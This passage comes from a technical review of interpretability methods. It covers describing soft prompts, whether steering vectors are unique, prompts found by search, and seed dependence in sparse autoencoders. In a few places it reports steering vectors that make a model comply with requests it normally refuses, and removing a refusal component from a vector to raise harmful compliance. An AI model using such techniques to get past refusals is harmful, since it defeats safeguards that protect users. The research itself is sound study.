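Another approach is to have the model describe its own soft prompt. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) does this with a method called InSPEcT. The method runs the model on the soft prompt and records its activations at one layer. It then runs the model on a text that lists descriptions of other tasks and ends in a row of placeholder tokens, replacing the placeholders' activations with the recorded ones. The model continues the text, ideally with a description of the soft prompt's task.

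The researchers tested two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each task they trained 12 prompts, three from different random starts at each of four lengths. The models often described these prompts accurately. For example, one description asked for the sentiment of a text and named both possible answers. Descriptions were generally better for prompts with higher accuracy. However, the researchers averaged the results over prompts of similar accuracy, so the results do not show whether three prompts that differed only in their start received the same description.

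Ramati and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of the starting point in an experiment on SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in it are misleading shortcuts because they happen to occur more often with one answer. They trained ten prompts from different random starts and asked the model which features each one used. The descriptions of the trained prompts contained more of these shortcut words than the descriptions of the untrained prompts. The model also tended to choose the answer associated with a shortcut word too often when that word appeared in the description, but not, on average, when it was absent. This is good evidence that the descriptions reflect something learned, because the comparison accounts for what the untrained prompts produced and the shortcut words predicted behaviour outside the description. However,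 the result is for the ten prompts together and does not measure how well they agreed with each other.

A fluent description can also come from the model's general knowledge rather than from the soft prompt. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) reports that familiar word associations can override the information in activations inserted in this way. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), neither of two methods for describing ordinary activations did better than a model with no access to them. Repeating the procedure without the soft prompt is therefore a useful control.

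*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* includes such a control. When the researchers asked the model directly what the soft prompt meant, it usually named the space that the search had started from. They also had the model describe the objects in each training image with the soft prompt in place, and summarised the descriptions as a written instruction. This instruction scored 12.5, while one produced the same way without the soft prompt scored 12.2. Using the soft prompt improved the instruction on ten sets of images and made it worse on the other ten. Most of the instruction's value therefore came from the procedure. The researchers did not repeat this test with prompts trained from other starting points.

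### Learned translation

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a translator to describe soft prompts instead of relying on the model's existing ability to do so. They made thousands of soft prompts for tasks with known descriptions and fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to produce each description from the soft prompt's vectors. They trained one translator only on classification tasks and another on a more varied set of 539 tasks.

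On new classification tasks, the translator named 80 per cent of the correct labels, while InSPEcT named none. InSPEcT depends heavily on which layers supply and receive the activations, and most of the 1,024 possible pairs produced nonsense. Even with the best pair, InSPEcT described a prompt that sorted sentences about musical instruments as being about telling Shakespeare from Marlowe. To find a good pair, the researchers also needed tasks whose descriptions they already knew.

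For the varied tasks, Kongsomjit and colleagues used each translation as an ordinary written prompt and scored how closely the answers matched the correct ones, from 0 to 1. The translations scored 0.22 and the original soft prompts about 0.7, so the translations kept roughly 32 per cent of the performance, compared with 13 per cent for InSPEcT. These figures somewhat overstate the translator's performance, because the researchers sampled ten translations of each prompt and used the one that worked best on training examples.

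Much of the remaining gap may not come from the translator, because even the correct descriptions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks. Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit with their mathematics prompt, which mainly made the model question and check its intermediate results. This soft prompt closed 86.8 per cent of the gap in their study, but a written instruction to do the same thing closed only 2.1 per cent. An accurate description can therefore leave out most of what makes the prompt work.

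The translator also learned from descriptions of each task, not of how a prompt solves it. It could correctly name all the labels for a prompt that got only 41 per cent of its answers right. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that such a prompt may contain the right instructions but that the model fails to carry them out. A reader can't tell from the translation that the prompt works poorly. The translation can also be fluent but wrong, as when the second translator described a prompt for rating film reviews as one for recognising invitations and requests to share a post.

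Kongsomjit and colleagues do not report translating several prompts trained for the same task from different starting points. If such prompts had different nearest words but the same translation, the translation would be unlikely to come from the starting point. It would also help to translate each prompt before training, as Ramati and colleagues did with their descriptions. If that translation already named the task, the name could not have come from the trained vectors.

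## Whether different steering vectors are the same answer

Researchers often describe a steering vector as the model's own direction for something, such as honesty or writing code. That description is hard to defend if an unrelated vector has the same effect, because the model's behaviour gives no reason to prefer one vector over the other. Either vector still supports the weaker claim that the model will write code if pushed in a suitable way. The two vectors can therefore count as one finding about behaviour, but they leave open how the model represents code. This reasoning assumes that their effects are the same.

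### Hundreds of vectors for writing code

A striking example is the 2024 post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*. Its author began with a vector from Mack and Turner's unsupervised search, which made the small model Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code when added at layer 8. The author recorded the average activations that this vector produced at layer 16 on one prompt, then used gradient descent to find other layer-8 vectors that produced the same result at layer 16. After each step, the program removed any part of the new vector that lay along the original or a previously found vector, so that all the vectors were orthogonal to one another.

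The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 vectors can be orthogonal to one another. The search produced 1,558 before the new ones shrank to zero. The author tested them on a request that the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors up to somewhere in the 800s made it respond with code, usually in Python. With later ones, it mostly refused or complied without code. A numerical comparison gives a slightly lower count, since the model's next-token probabilities stayed very close to those under the original vector only until about the 700th.

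The original vector had a length of 7, and the new ones that worked were much longer. When the author shortened some of them to 7, the model refused as usual. Averaging the vectors also mostly destroyed the effect. With the average of the first two, the model sometimes wrote code and sometimes refused. With the average of the first three, it complied but wrote no code, and with the average of the first 20, it refused.

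The author offers two explanations and is not fully convinced by either. One is that the model may store common features redundantly. It has to combine "code" with many other features, and having several directions for code would let it use whichever one interferes least with the rest. More common features should then have more directions. This fits the results, since the author found many matches for the code vector and for one that made the model comply with requests it normally refuses, but few for vectors that made it talk like an alien species or set science problems. However, the author noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and doubts that a model would need 800 directions for code.

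Alternatively, the vectors may be adversarial, exploiting the later layers with activations that never occur in ordinary use, much as noise images exploit a classifier. Their length supports this. The author counters that the search did not penalize length, that the vectors also worked on other prompts, and that their number differed greatly between behaviours. These objections seem fairly weak. A vector can work on many prompts without ever arising in ordinary use, and some behaviours may be easier to trigger artificially. The author suggests a better test, having the model write code many times and checking whether any of the vectors is strongly present in its activations.

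Part of the extra length follows from geometry. Suppose that the layers in between were linear, so that adding v changed the later activations by Mv for some fixed matrix M, and that k orthogonal vectors of length L all produced the same change b. Their average would produce

M(v₁ + … + v_k)/k = (b + … + b)/k = b,

so it would work as well as any of them. But the average of k orthogonal vectors of length L has a length of only L/√k. Each vector must therefore be at least √k times as long as the shortest one that works. For 800 vectors, this is a factor of about 28. A search that demands so many orthogonal solutions will find long ones even in a simple linear system, so their length is weaker evidence of anything adversarial than it first appears.

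The same calculation predicts that the averages should have worked, but they mostly did not, so the layers evidently do not respond linearly to vectors of this size. The 800 vectors are therefore more like separate peaks, or points along a curved ridge, and are unlikely to be one useful direction with different irrelevant parts added.

The experiment shows that many solutions exist, but it doesn't show that random starts would find them, because the program required the solutions to be orthogonal, as Mack and Turner did in some of their runs.

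### Adding a direction that the output ignores

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering vectors are never unique, for much the same reason that a search cannot correct a flat direction. If v is small, its effect on a prompt x is approximately

o(x, v) ≈ o(x, 0) + J(x)v.

Here o is the list of logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. J(x) is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each logit changes with each activation. Suppose that some vector v₀ lies in the null space of J(x), which means that J(x)v₀ = 0. Then

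J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v,

and v + v₀ has the same approximate effect as v. So does v plus any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many vectors that nobody could tell apart from the output.

The algebra is correct, but its practical importance depends on whether real models have such directions. A direction has to be in the null space for every prompt, because J depends on x. In a model with two activations and one output, the output might depend only on the first activation for one prompt and only on the second for another. The Jacobians would then be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their null spaces would share only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise this problem and argue that prompts share most of their null space because the model's weights determine it.

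There may also be no exact null space. J has a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every activation. The researchers roughly estimate about 50,000 rows and 2,000 to 8,000 columns, which is enough rows for every direction to have some effect. They rely instead on directions whose effect is very small. To estimate how many there are, they recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied noticeably. They found at most 63 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

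This is weak evidence about J. If each prompt supplies one list of activations, 200 prompts can reveal at most 200 directions, regardless of the model. Later layers may also respond to directions in which activations rarely vary. If the long code vectors are adversarial, they are examples of unusual directions with large effects. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check whether their estimate matches the null space of J.

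### Tests on two models and five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the argument by steering the chat versions of both models towards formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed v as the average difference in middle-layer activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, which requires no starting point. Other models scored the resulting text for the trait. They report Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

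The main test added a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to v. The text scored much the same with and without the addition. Over ten such vectors, the average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, close to the roughly 0.11 that chance alone would give with 100 test prompts. With 50 vectors per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 and exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of model and trait.

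However, a vector of length 1 may be small compared with v. If v had a length of 10, adding the vector would rotate v by less than six degrees, and the model would probably produce similar text even if it had no null space.

The researchers also compared v with a vector from principal component analysis, the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosine similarities between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while d stayed at or below about 0.25. They consider sentiment in Llama the most striking case, because the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (−0.54) but differed in effect by only 0.19. The simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much, although both could have raised it equally if the parts that oppose each other had no effect. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the analysis could equally well have returned its vector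 reversed, which should have roughly the opposite effect if the model responds linearly.

A comparison with the unsteered model would help to show whether two vectors are equivalent, but the tables give effect sizes only between one kind of steered text and another. A difference of 0.12 standard deviations between two vectors would be good evidence that they are equivalent if steering raised formality by 1.5, but almost no evidence if it raised formality by only 0.1. The researchers varied the steering strength from zero upwards, and state that the vectors reliably shift behaviour in the intended direction. They describe how closely the two sets of scores matched but give no effect size for the shift.

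Another of their tests found larger differences, with d about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts similar to those used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy scoring of these traits. They may be right, but such noisy scores are also weak evidence that two vectors are equivalent.

One test, in an appendix, does include the unsteered model. It measures how far steering with v moves the logits, and how much further adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moves them.

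| Trait | Llama: steering with v | Llama: adding the orthogonal vector | Qwen: steering with v | Qwen: adding the orthogonal vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 119 | 64 | 44 | 41 |
| Sentiment | 88 | 62 | 68 | 63 |
| Truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 113 | 118 |
| Politeness | 117 | 99 | 53 | 53 |
| Agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 76 | 65 |

In Qwen, the orthogonal vectors moved the logits about as much as steering did, whereas a vector in the null space would not move them.

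Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that orthogonal vectors are less disruptive, because replacing v with a random vector of the same length moved the logits further than adding an orthogonal vector to v. But replacing v also removes its effect, so a larger change is to be expected. If the removed and added effects are at right angles, as unrelated changes in thousands of dimensions usually are, Pythagoras' theorem gives the size of the combined change. For formality in Qwen it is √(43.7² + 40.9²), or about 60, close to the measured 58. The orthogonal vectors therefore seem no less disruptive than any other random vector of that length.

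None of this refutes the argument, since some directions may well have almost no effect. The experiments suggest that a random vector can change the output considerably while leaving the score for one trait about the same, perhaps because its effects on the trait cancel out across the text. Anyone who examined more than that one score could still distinguish two vectors whose outputs differ in this way.

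### Different vectors with a measured effect

Other studies compare each vector with no steering, which makes it easier to judge whether different vectors do the same thing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports the effects of steering Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions, with each set about one behaviour. The vectors came from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. The cosine similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. On average, all seven types increased the model's preference for the intended answer, and none was clearly better than the others. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the rest.

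For individual questions, the agreement was much weaker. Some pairs of prompt types had a negative correlation, so one vector tended to work better on questions where the other worked worse. About a third of all answers moved in the wrong direction. Vectors with the same average effect may therefore work on different questions, so the averages alone don't show that the vectors are interchangeable.

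Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built vectors to make models' written reasoning include more of what influences their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it, and measured how often the reasoning mentioned the hint. They built two kinds of vector by averaging and two by gradient descent. All four increased mentions of the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points over no steering in Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions. The vectors had little consistent effect in the two smaller models.

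On GPQA, a different set of questions, the gradient-trained vectors were almost orthogonal to the averaged ones, with cosine similarities within 0.04 of zero. But the main averaged vector raised the rate there by only six points, with a margin of error of nine. Vectors that do almost nothing can easily point in different directions, so these similarities are not clear evidence that unrelated vectors can have the same large effect.

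A better example from the same study is a vector built from BBH, a third set of questions. Its cosine similarity with the averaged vector built from MMLU was only 0.04, yet it still made the model mention the hint more often on MMLU. However, the researchers added one vector at layer 3 and the other at layer 10, and the layers in between may turn the first into something like the second. Comparing the activations at a later layer, as the "write code" author did, would help show whether this happens.

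Averaging and gradient descent do not always find equally good vectors. Meral and colleagues used both to find vectors that make an image generator imitate a copy of itself that had received further training by reinforcement learning. On rendering text in images, averaged vectors recovered 21.5 per cent of the gain from that training, while vectors fitted by gradient descent recovered 94.4 per cent. The fitted vectors kept 96 per cent of their gain after the researchers removed their component along the averaged ones. On a measure of human preference, however, the averaged vectors pointed in nearly the right direction and were mainly too short.

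The same study suggests a way to compare interventions other than by direction. In the generator, the parts that process the image take information from the parts that process the prompt. The researchers replaced that prompt information with the prompt information from the unsteered model. Most of the gain disappeared, both for the fitted vectors and for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Both methods therefore seem to work by the same route, although the vectors add a constant and the training changes the weights. If two orthogonal code vectors also lost most of their effect under the same kind of replacement, that would be much stronger evidence that they are the same answer than similar output text would be.

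### Repeated runs and different starts

Most evidence on whether steering vectors are repeatable concerns the choice of examples. In Braun's experiments, most vectors averaged from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs. This overstates the agreement somewhat, because the 100 pairs were among the 500.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma-2-2B, using a method that identifies connected SAE features and combines their directions into a vector. Vectors built from two random draws of examples had average cosine similarities of 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The sets of connections were less consistent, with an overlap of 77 per cent for toxicity and 58 per cent for sycophancy. Averaging many features hides differences in which ones the method selected, so a stable vector is not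 evidence that the underlying explanation is stable.

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, come closer to testing the effect of a starting point. They split a steering vector into parts by training a small SAE on thousands of differences between individual activations. One set of differences was between biomedical and general answers, and the other was between unsafe and safe answers. Language models then described each part and discarded those that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. The researchers ran the whole procedure with two random seeds.

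| Model and layer | Biomedical parts, two seeds | Unsafe-answer parts, two seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 4 and 6 | 7 and 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 4 and 6 | 5 and 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 2 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 5 |

Both seeds produced similar themes, such as cell signalling, disease, treatment and research studies, but they differed in the number of parts and how finely they divided a theme. In one Qwen layer, for example, one seed gave a single part for discussing diseases and complications, while the other gave separate parts for diseases and clinical risk. The researchers therefore do not claim that their division is the only correct one. The number of parts also depends on the size of the SAE. In one setting, it rose from 7 to 33 when the researchers increased the SAE's dictionary from 16 entries to 128.

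This comparison is limited because the researchers matched the parts by their written descriptions and did not report cosine similarities between seeds, so two parts described as "disease" could point in different directions. Some of the variation may also come from the language models that wrote and filtered the descriptions. An intervention that had similar effects with both seeds is stronger evidence of agreement. In layer 13 of Qwen, the vector for unsafe answers contained a part for refusing requests, and removing it raised a score for harmful compliance from 0.06 to 0.35 with one seed and from 0.10 to 0.37 with the other. In layer 23 of Llama, however, only one seed produced a part that the researchers could identify as refusal.

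Few studies have directly tested whether gradient-trained steering vectors reach the same solution from many random starts. Mack and Turner started their runs from random vectors, but their score rewarded any large change, so the runs could differ because they found different behaviours. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues trained only one vector for each method and setting. A direct test would train many vectors for one fixed behaviour from independent starts, without requiring the vectors to be orthogonal, then compare their directions and their effects relative to an unsteered model.

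Meral and colleagues ran the closest existing test, on image generators. They got nearly the same gain with three different seeds, and also when they started from zero and from the averaged vectors. But the results from those last two starts had a cosine similarity of only 0.33. The run that started from the averaged vectors ended with a similarity of 0.97 to its own start. The change training made to that start had a similarity of 0.90 to the result of the run from zero.

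A small calculation shows how these numbers fit together. Suppose a run starts from a vector of length 4 that has no effect on the score, and training adds a useful vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The result has a cosine similarity of 4/√17, or 0.97, with the starting vector. A run from zero would produce only the useful vector, which has a similarity of 1/√17, or 0.24, with the first result. The two results look almost unrelated, although training added the same useful vector in both runs. The averaged vectors in the real experiment had some effect of their own, so this example matches the experiment only approximately.

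Random starts could cause the same confusion. Suppose two runs began from unrelated random vectors, and training added the same vector to both. If the starting vectors were three times as long as the added one, the results would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Researchers comparing such runs should therefore subtract each starting vector, then check whether the remainder produces the behaviour on its own.

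## Whether a text prompt found by search shows what a model already does

Unlike a steering vector, a text prompt found by search consists of real tokens that anyone can read and type in. If such a prompt makes a model name the right city, that does not by itself show that the model already knew the fact. Nor does a prompt that strongly activates a neuron prove that the neuron detects what the text describes. The search may have supplied part of the answer, and a different starting text may lead to a different prompt.

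### Changing one token at a time

A search over text usually replaces only one token at a time, so each step can reach very few of the possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁶ possible texts of 12 tokens, but only about 600,000 of them differ from a given text by a single token. Even these are too many to try, so the program uses the gradient to suggest replacements. The gradient is only a rough guide, because replacing one token with another is a large change. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) found in *ADAPT* that the replacements suggested by the gradient were not much more likely than others to improve a text, although they accounted for a large share of the total gain.

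The starting text can limit what a search finds. Suppose a unit's activation is 8 for "San Francisco", 5 for "New York" and 1 for every other pair of words, and each word is one token. A search that starts from "San Diego" reaches "San Francisco" in one replacement. A search that starts from "New Jersey" reaches "New York" and stops, because any further replacement lowers the activation to 1. A search that starts from "good morning" has nothing to guide it, because no single replacement changes the activation.

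Real searches have the same problem. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that when an important word consists of two tokens, replacing only one of them makes the text less natural and may not raise the activation. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) notes that some improvements require replacing several tokens at once.

### Texts that activate a neuron or feature

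Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token texts t with a high value of

f(t) + (λ/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | earlier tokens).

Here f(t) is the activation of the chosen neuron and n is the number of tokens. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards text to which a language model assigns high probability. The program improved eight texts at once, each with a different λ, for 300 rounds.

This search was run 60 times on one neuron of Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, starting from random tokens each time. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Almost every text with an activation above 5 contained a phrase for introducing examples, such as "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" or the misspelling "exmaple". Random tokens are very unlikely to contain these phrases, so finding them repeatedly is good evidence that the neuron responds to them. Below 5, many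 other kinds of text activated the neuron, and someone who had seen only the run that stopped at 2.4 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Results for other neurons were less clear. For one in an earlier layer, even the texts that activated it most strongly included words like "modules", numbered list items and the word "depending", with no obvious connection between them.

A high score does not show that the target means anything, because a search can also find high-scoring text for random directions, which probably don't correspond to any concept. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and searched for text whose activations pointed in each direction. The search found texts that scored far higher than 1,024 random texts. They also scored higher than the best passages in 100 million tokens of ordinary text, except when the researchers restricted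 the search to fairly natural wording.

Cardoso and colleagues tested the effect of the starting text more directly. They searched for texts that activate SAE features of the model Gemma 2 2B, using 50 features, most of them difficult to activate. For each feature, they ran three searches from a fluent text written by a language model and three from a string of random tokens. Runs from the same start reached different activations, with a median gap of 0.20 times the feature's strongest activation on a large collection of text. The fluent start did better in 62 per cent of comparisons. However, the researchers chose these two starts because they had given the best and worst average results out of six in earlier runs, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much a typical choice matters. Because runs from the same start vary this much, comparing one run from each of two texts would provide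 little evidence about which text was better.

Three people then rated how clearly the texts for 60 features showed the pattern that each feature responds to. For the basic search method, ratings rose with activation (a correlation of 0.65), and texts that activated a feature more than its strongest collected example were nearly always easy to interpret. This fits the "example" neuron, where only the strong results agreed. But the raters had already seen a description of each feature and some typical examples, so the ratings show that people could recognize a known pattern in strong texts, which is easier than discovering the pattern from the texts alone.

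Graham and colleagues ran three searches for each of 205 SAE features, each from a different random piece of web text. They do not report how closely the three results agreed, but they give cases where the search corrected an earlier explanation. The collected examples for one feature suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but texts about famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another feature responded mostly to the number "1", and its published description was misleading. For about 95 per cent of the Gemma features tested, the basic search found text of roughly normal fluency that activated the feature more strongly than any collected example. A search can therefore reveal responses that a limited collection of text misses, as long as someone then checks them on new text.

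### Unreadable texts that work like a readable prompt

Searches can also look for a text that has the same effect as a known prompt. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary requests, such as "Describe the star formation process", and generated 100 answers to each with the chat model Vicuna-7B. They then searched for another prompt p that made these answers d₁, d₂, … as probable as possible:

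p* = arg max Σ log P(dᵢ | p).

They compared a found prompt with the original by averaging log P(d | original) − log P(d | found) over the answers d. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two prompts give every answer the same probability.

For the request about stars, the search returned a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. GPT-4's readable paraphrase, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. The researchers call such garbled strings evil twins, but they are not exact equivalents of the original prompts. At a divergence of 4.4, a typical answer is still about 80 times less probable after the twin than after the original, although the difference per token is small in a long answer.

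Melamed and colleagues started searches from arbitrary tokens and from a prompt that GPT-4 suggested after reading the answers. The search from GPT-4's suggestion came closer to the original for 90 per cent of the requests, but its results often kept words from that suggestion. For the question "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", GPT-4 suggested "Describe strategies for making a city more eco-friendly." The search from this suggestion kept "making a city more eco" and replaced most of the rest with fragments. The search from arbitrary tokens ended with a string containing "ways", "city" and "clean". These words are better evidence of what the model needs to give such answers, because GPT-4 did not supply them.

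In another case, the search that started from GPT-4's suggestion returned it unchanged. The original prompt asked for the meaning of "I see not the waves but the hand of God". The suggestion contained the whole quotation and had a divergence of 1.2. The search from arbitrary tokens never found the quotation and ended at a divergence of 36.8. It is hard to rebuild a particular sentence one token at a time unless partial versions of it also improve the score.

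Even when a search succeeds, the string it finds may be one of very many with the same effect. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied 208 ten-token strings that made Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a natural text did. They could shorten 73 per cent of the strings without changing the continuation. They then tried replacing each remaining token, one at a time, with each of 10,000 common tokens. About 76 per cent of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged, and the median number of substitutes was 15. They did not test combinations of substitutes, but if three tokens in a string had 15 substitutes each and every combination worked, the string would be one of 16³ = 4,096 with the same effect.

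Much of a found string may therefore be accidental, like the part of a vector that lies along a flat direction. But some tokens are much harder to replace. The last token almost never had a substitute, and when a token had only a few substitutes, they tended to have related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". One string that led the model to write about the body attacking its own tissues contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies". Testing which tokens are hard to replace is a better way to interpret such a string than trying to read all of it.

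If a string also works on other models, its effect is less likely to depend on a quirk of one model. Melamed and colleagues gave 14 models the 100 twins that started from GPT-4's suggestions and had GPT-4 rate whether each response answered the original request. The share with the top rating ranged from 36 per cent for Claude 3 Haiku to 75 per cent for Gemini Pro, compared with 71 per cent for Vicuna-7B itself. But a capable model could probably guess the request from a fragment like "making a city more eco", so some of this success may come from readable words left over from GPT-4's suggestions.

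One test, using searches from arbitrary tokens, measured how well strings found on one Pythia model worked on another. Strings found on the 70-million-parameter model had an average divergence of 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, while strings found on the larger model itself averaged 19.7. Some of what the search found on the smaller model was therefore specific to that model.

Researchers also search over text to find adversarial prompts, which are meant to make a model misbehave. The starting text affects both whether the search succeeds and which string it finds.

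### Whether the search taught the model the answers

A prompt that works from several starting points may still work because of the examples used in the search. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, investigated this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks. The test contained up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. BERT answered correctly 31.1 per cent of the time with handwritten prompts like "Dante was born in" followed by a blank. AutoPrompt, an earlier search method that starts from a row of blanks and finds five tokens for each relation, raised the score to 42.2 per cent. Zhong and colleagues reached 48.6 per cent with OptiPrompt, which learns a soft prompt for each relation instead.

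The higher scores of prompts found by search may not mean that BERT has stored many more facts than the handwritten prompts reveal, because a search can also pick up patterns in the answers. OptiPrompt's average score was similar whether it started from ten random vectors (48.1 per cent) or from the handwritten prompts (48.6 per cent). But each search chose its prompt using up to 1,000 other facts about the same relation, and those facts contain patterns. In the test, for example, 72 per cent of the questions about which continent something is on had the answer "Antarctica". A prompt that made BERT output "Antarctica" every time would get 72 per cent of them right without drawing on any knowledge of the places.

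To see how much a search could achieve this way, the researchers repeated it on a network with BERT's structure but random weights, a random-network control like the one Cadena and colleagues used for images. The untrained network contains no facts, so any success must come from the examples used in the search. The first two columns of the table show the results, on a slightly smaller set of facts. The last two columns show trained BERT's results on the full set, split by whether the facts were guessable. The researchers called a fact guessable if any of three simple or initially untrained models could predict it after learning from the same examples.

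| Prompts | Trained BERT | Random weights | Guessable facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 30.6% | not tested | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt (tokens) | 44.6% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt (vectors) | 50.8% | 19.9% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt got about a fifth of the answers right on an untrained network, mostly by making it give the most common answer. AutoPrompt got none right on that network, but with trained BERT its prompts did more than draw out facts the model had learned. They also exploited patterns in the examples. As the last two columns show, AutoPrompt gained 26.7 percentage points over handwritten prompts on guessable facts and only 2.4 on the others. For six relations, its prompts made trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time. One made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about the position a person held. AutoPrompt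 probably failed on the untrained network because five tokens were too few to control it. So although success on an untrained network is a clear warning that a search can produce right answers the model hasn't learned, failure there doesn't rule this out.

Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts that BERT knows. BERT may know some of the facts that are easy to guess, so subtraction could remove real knowledge. Some of the remaining facts may also be predictable from patterns that the three models missed. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the remaining facts is the best evidence here that a search can draw out knowledge that handwritten prompts miss, and it is much smaller than the overall gain of about 17 points.

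Researchers can apply the same control to texts that activate a neuron and to SAEs. Correlational methods can produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks. Cardoso and colleagues suggest that searching for inputs avoids this problem because the inputs cause the activation, but an input can cause activation in an untrained network too. To claim that a neuron has learned to detect something, researchers need to show that the search finds clearer or more consistent texts in the trained network than in a random one. Thompson and colleagues came close to such a control when they tested random directions, and their search found high-scoring texts even though it wasn't targeting a learned feature.

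### What a model can be made to do and what it tends to do

Even if a prompt passes the control, it may show only that some input produces the result, which is weak evidence of what the model already does. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that many common building blocks of neural networks can almost always produce any output from some input. In practice, a short text is often enough. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) reports that prompts of up to ten tokens could produce any of the 75 most likely next tokens at least 85 per cent of the time, and that prompts of four or fewer could make even some of the least likely tokens the most likely.

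A prompt found by search can be better evidence of what a model already does if it is much shorter than the text it produces. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) tests whether a model has memorized a text by searching for the shortest prompt that produces it exactly. A five-token prompt that produces a whole page can't contain the page, so most of the content must come from the model. By contrast, the ten-token strings that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied produced continuations of only 8.4 tokens on average, so the strings could have carried much of the content. Failure to find a short prompt is weaker evidence about memorization, because the search may have been unable to reach one from its starting text.

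*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws a useful distinction for facts. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, but knows it only if it gives the right answer however someone phrases the question. A tendency lies between these two and depends on which prompts people actually use. If w(p) is the share of ordinary use made up by prompt p, the model's tendency to produce a response y is

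T(y) = Σ w(p) · P(y | p).

The overall probability that a model produces an output y is T(y), the sum of w(p)P(y | p) over all prompts p, where w(p) is the fraction of prompts that are p. A garbled string that always produces y but makes up only one in a billion prompts adds one billionth to this sum. A search maximizes P(y | p) and ignores w(p), so its success gives almost no information about T(y). Penalizing unnatural text helps a little, but a fluent sentence can be just as rare.

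A single handwritten prompt is also an unreliable test of what a model already does. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that asking in varied ways revealed more knowledge than the best single prompt. A search can suggest abilities worth checking, but measuring what a model tends to do requires a range of ordinary prompts that the researcher did not choose for their effect.

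In a story from Graham and colleagues, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economic experts find it to be either "rash" or "sound". The search rewrote one sentence in the middle, originally about the politician's research, to make "rash" more likely. The new sentence was nonsensical and contained "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which point to the medical meaning of "rash". In a sample of 20 stories, eight of the rewritten sentences included the target word itself. The model can evidently be led to write "rash", but to find out whether it tends to judge healthcare plans that way, researchers would have to give it many ordinary descriptions of such plans and count how often it answers "rash".

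## Whether the features that change with the seed matter to the model

A search for a steering vector or a text prompt gives one result per run, while training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives thousands of features. Comparing two SAEs that differ only in their seed therefore shows how often features recur and which kinds do. This has made SAEs the best-studied case of seed dependence.

### How an SAE learns its features

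An SAE takes an activation vector h from one layer of a model and rewrites it in two steps. The encoder computes a list z of non-negative numbers, one for each feature, and the decoder turns the list back into a vector:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

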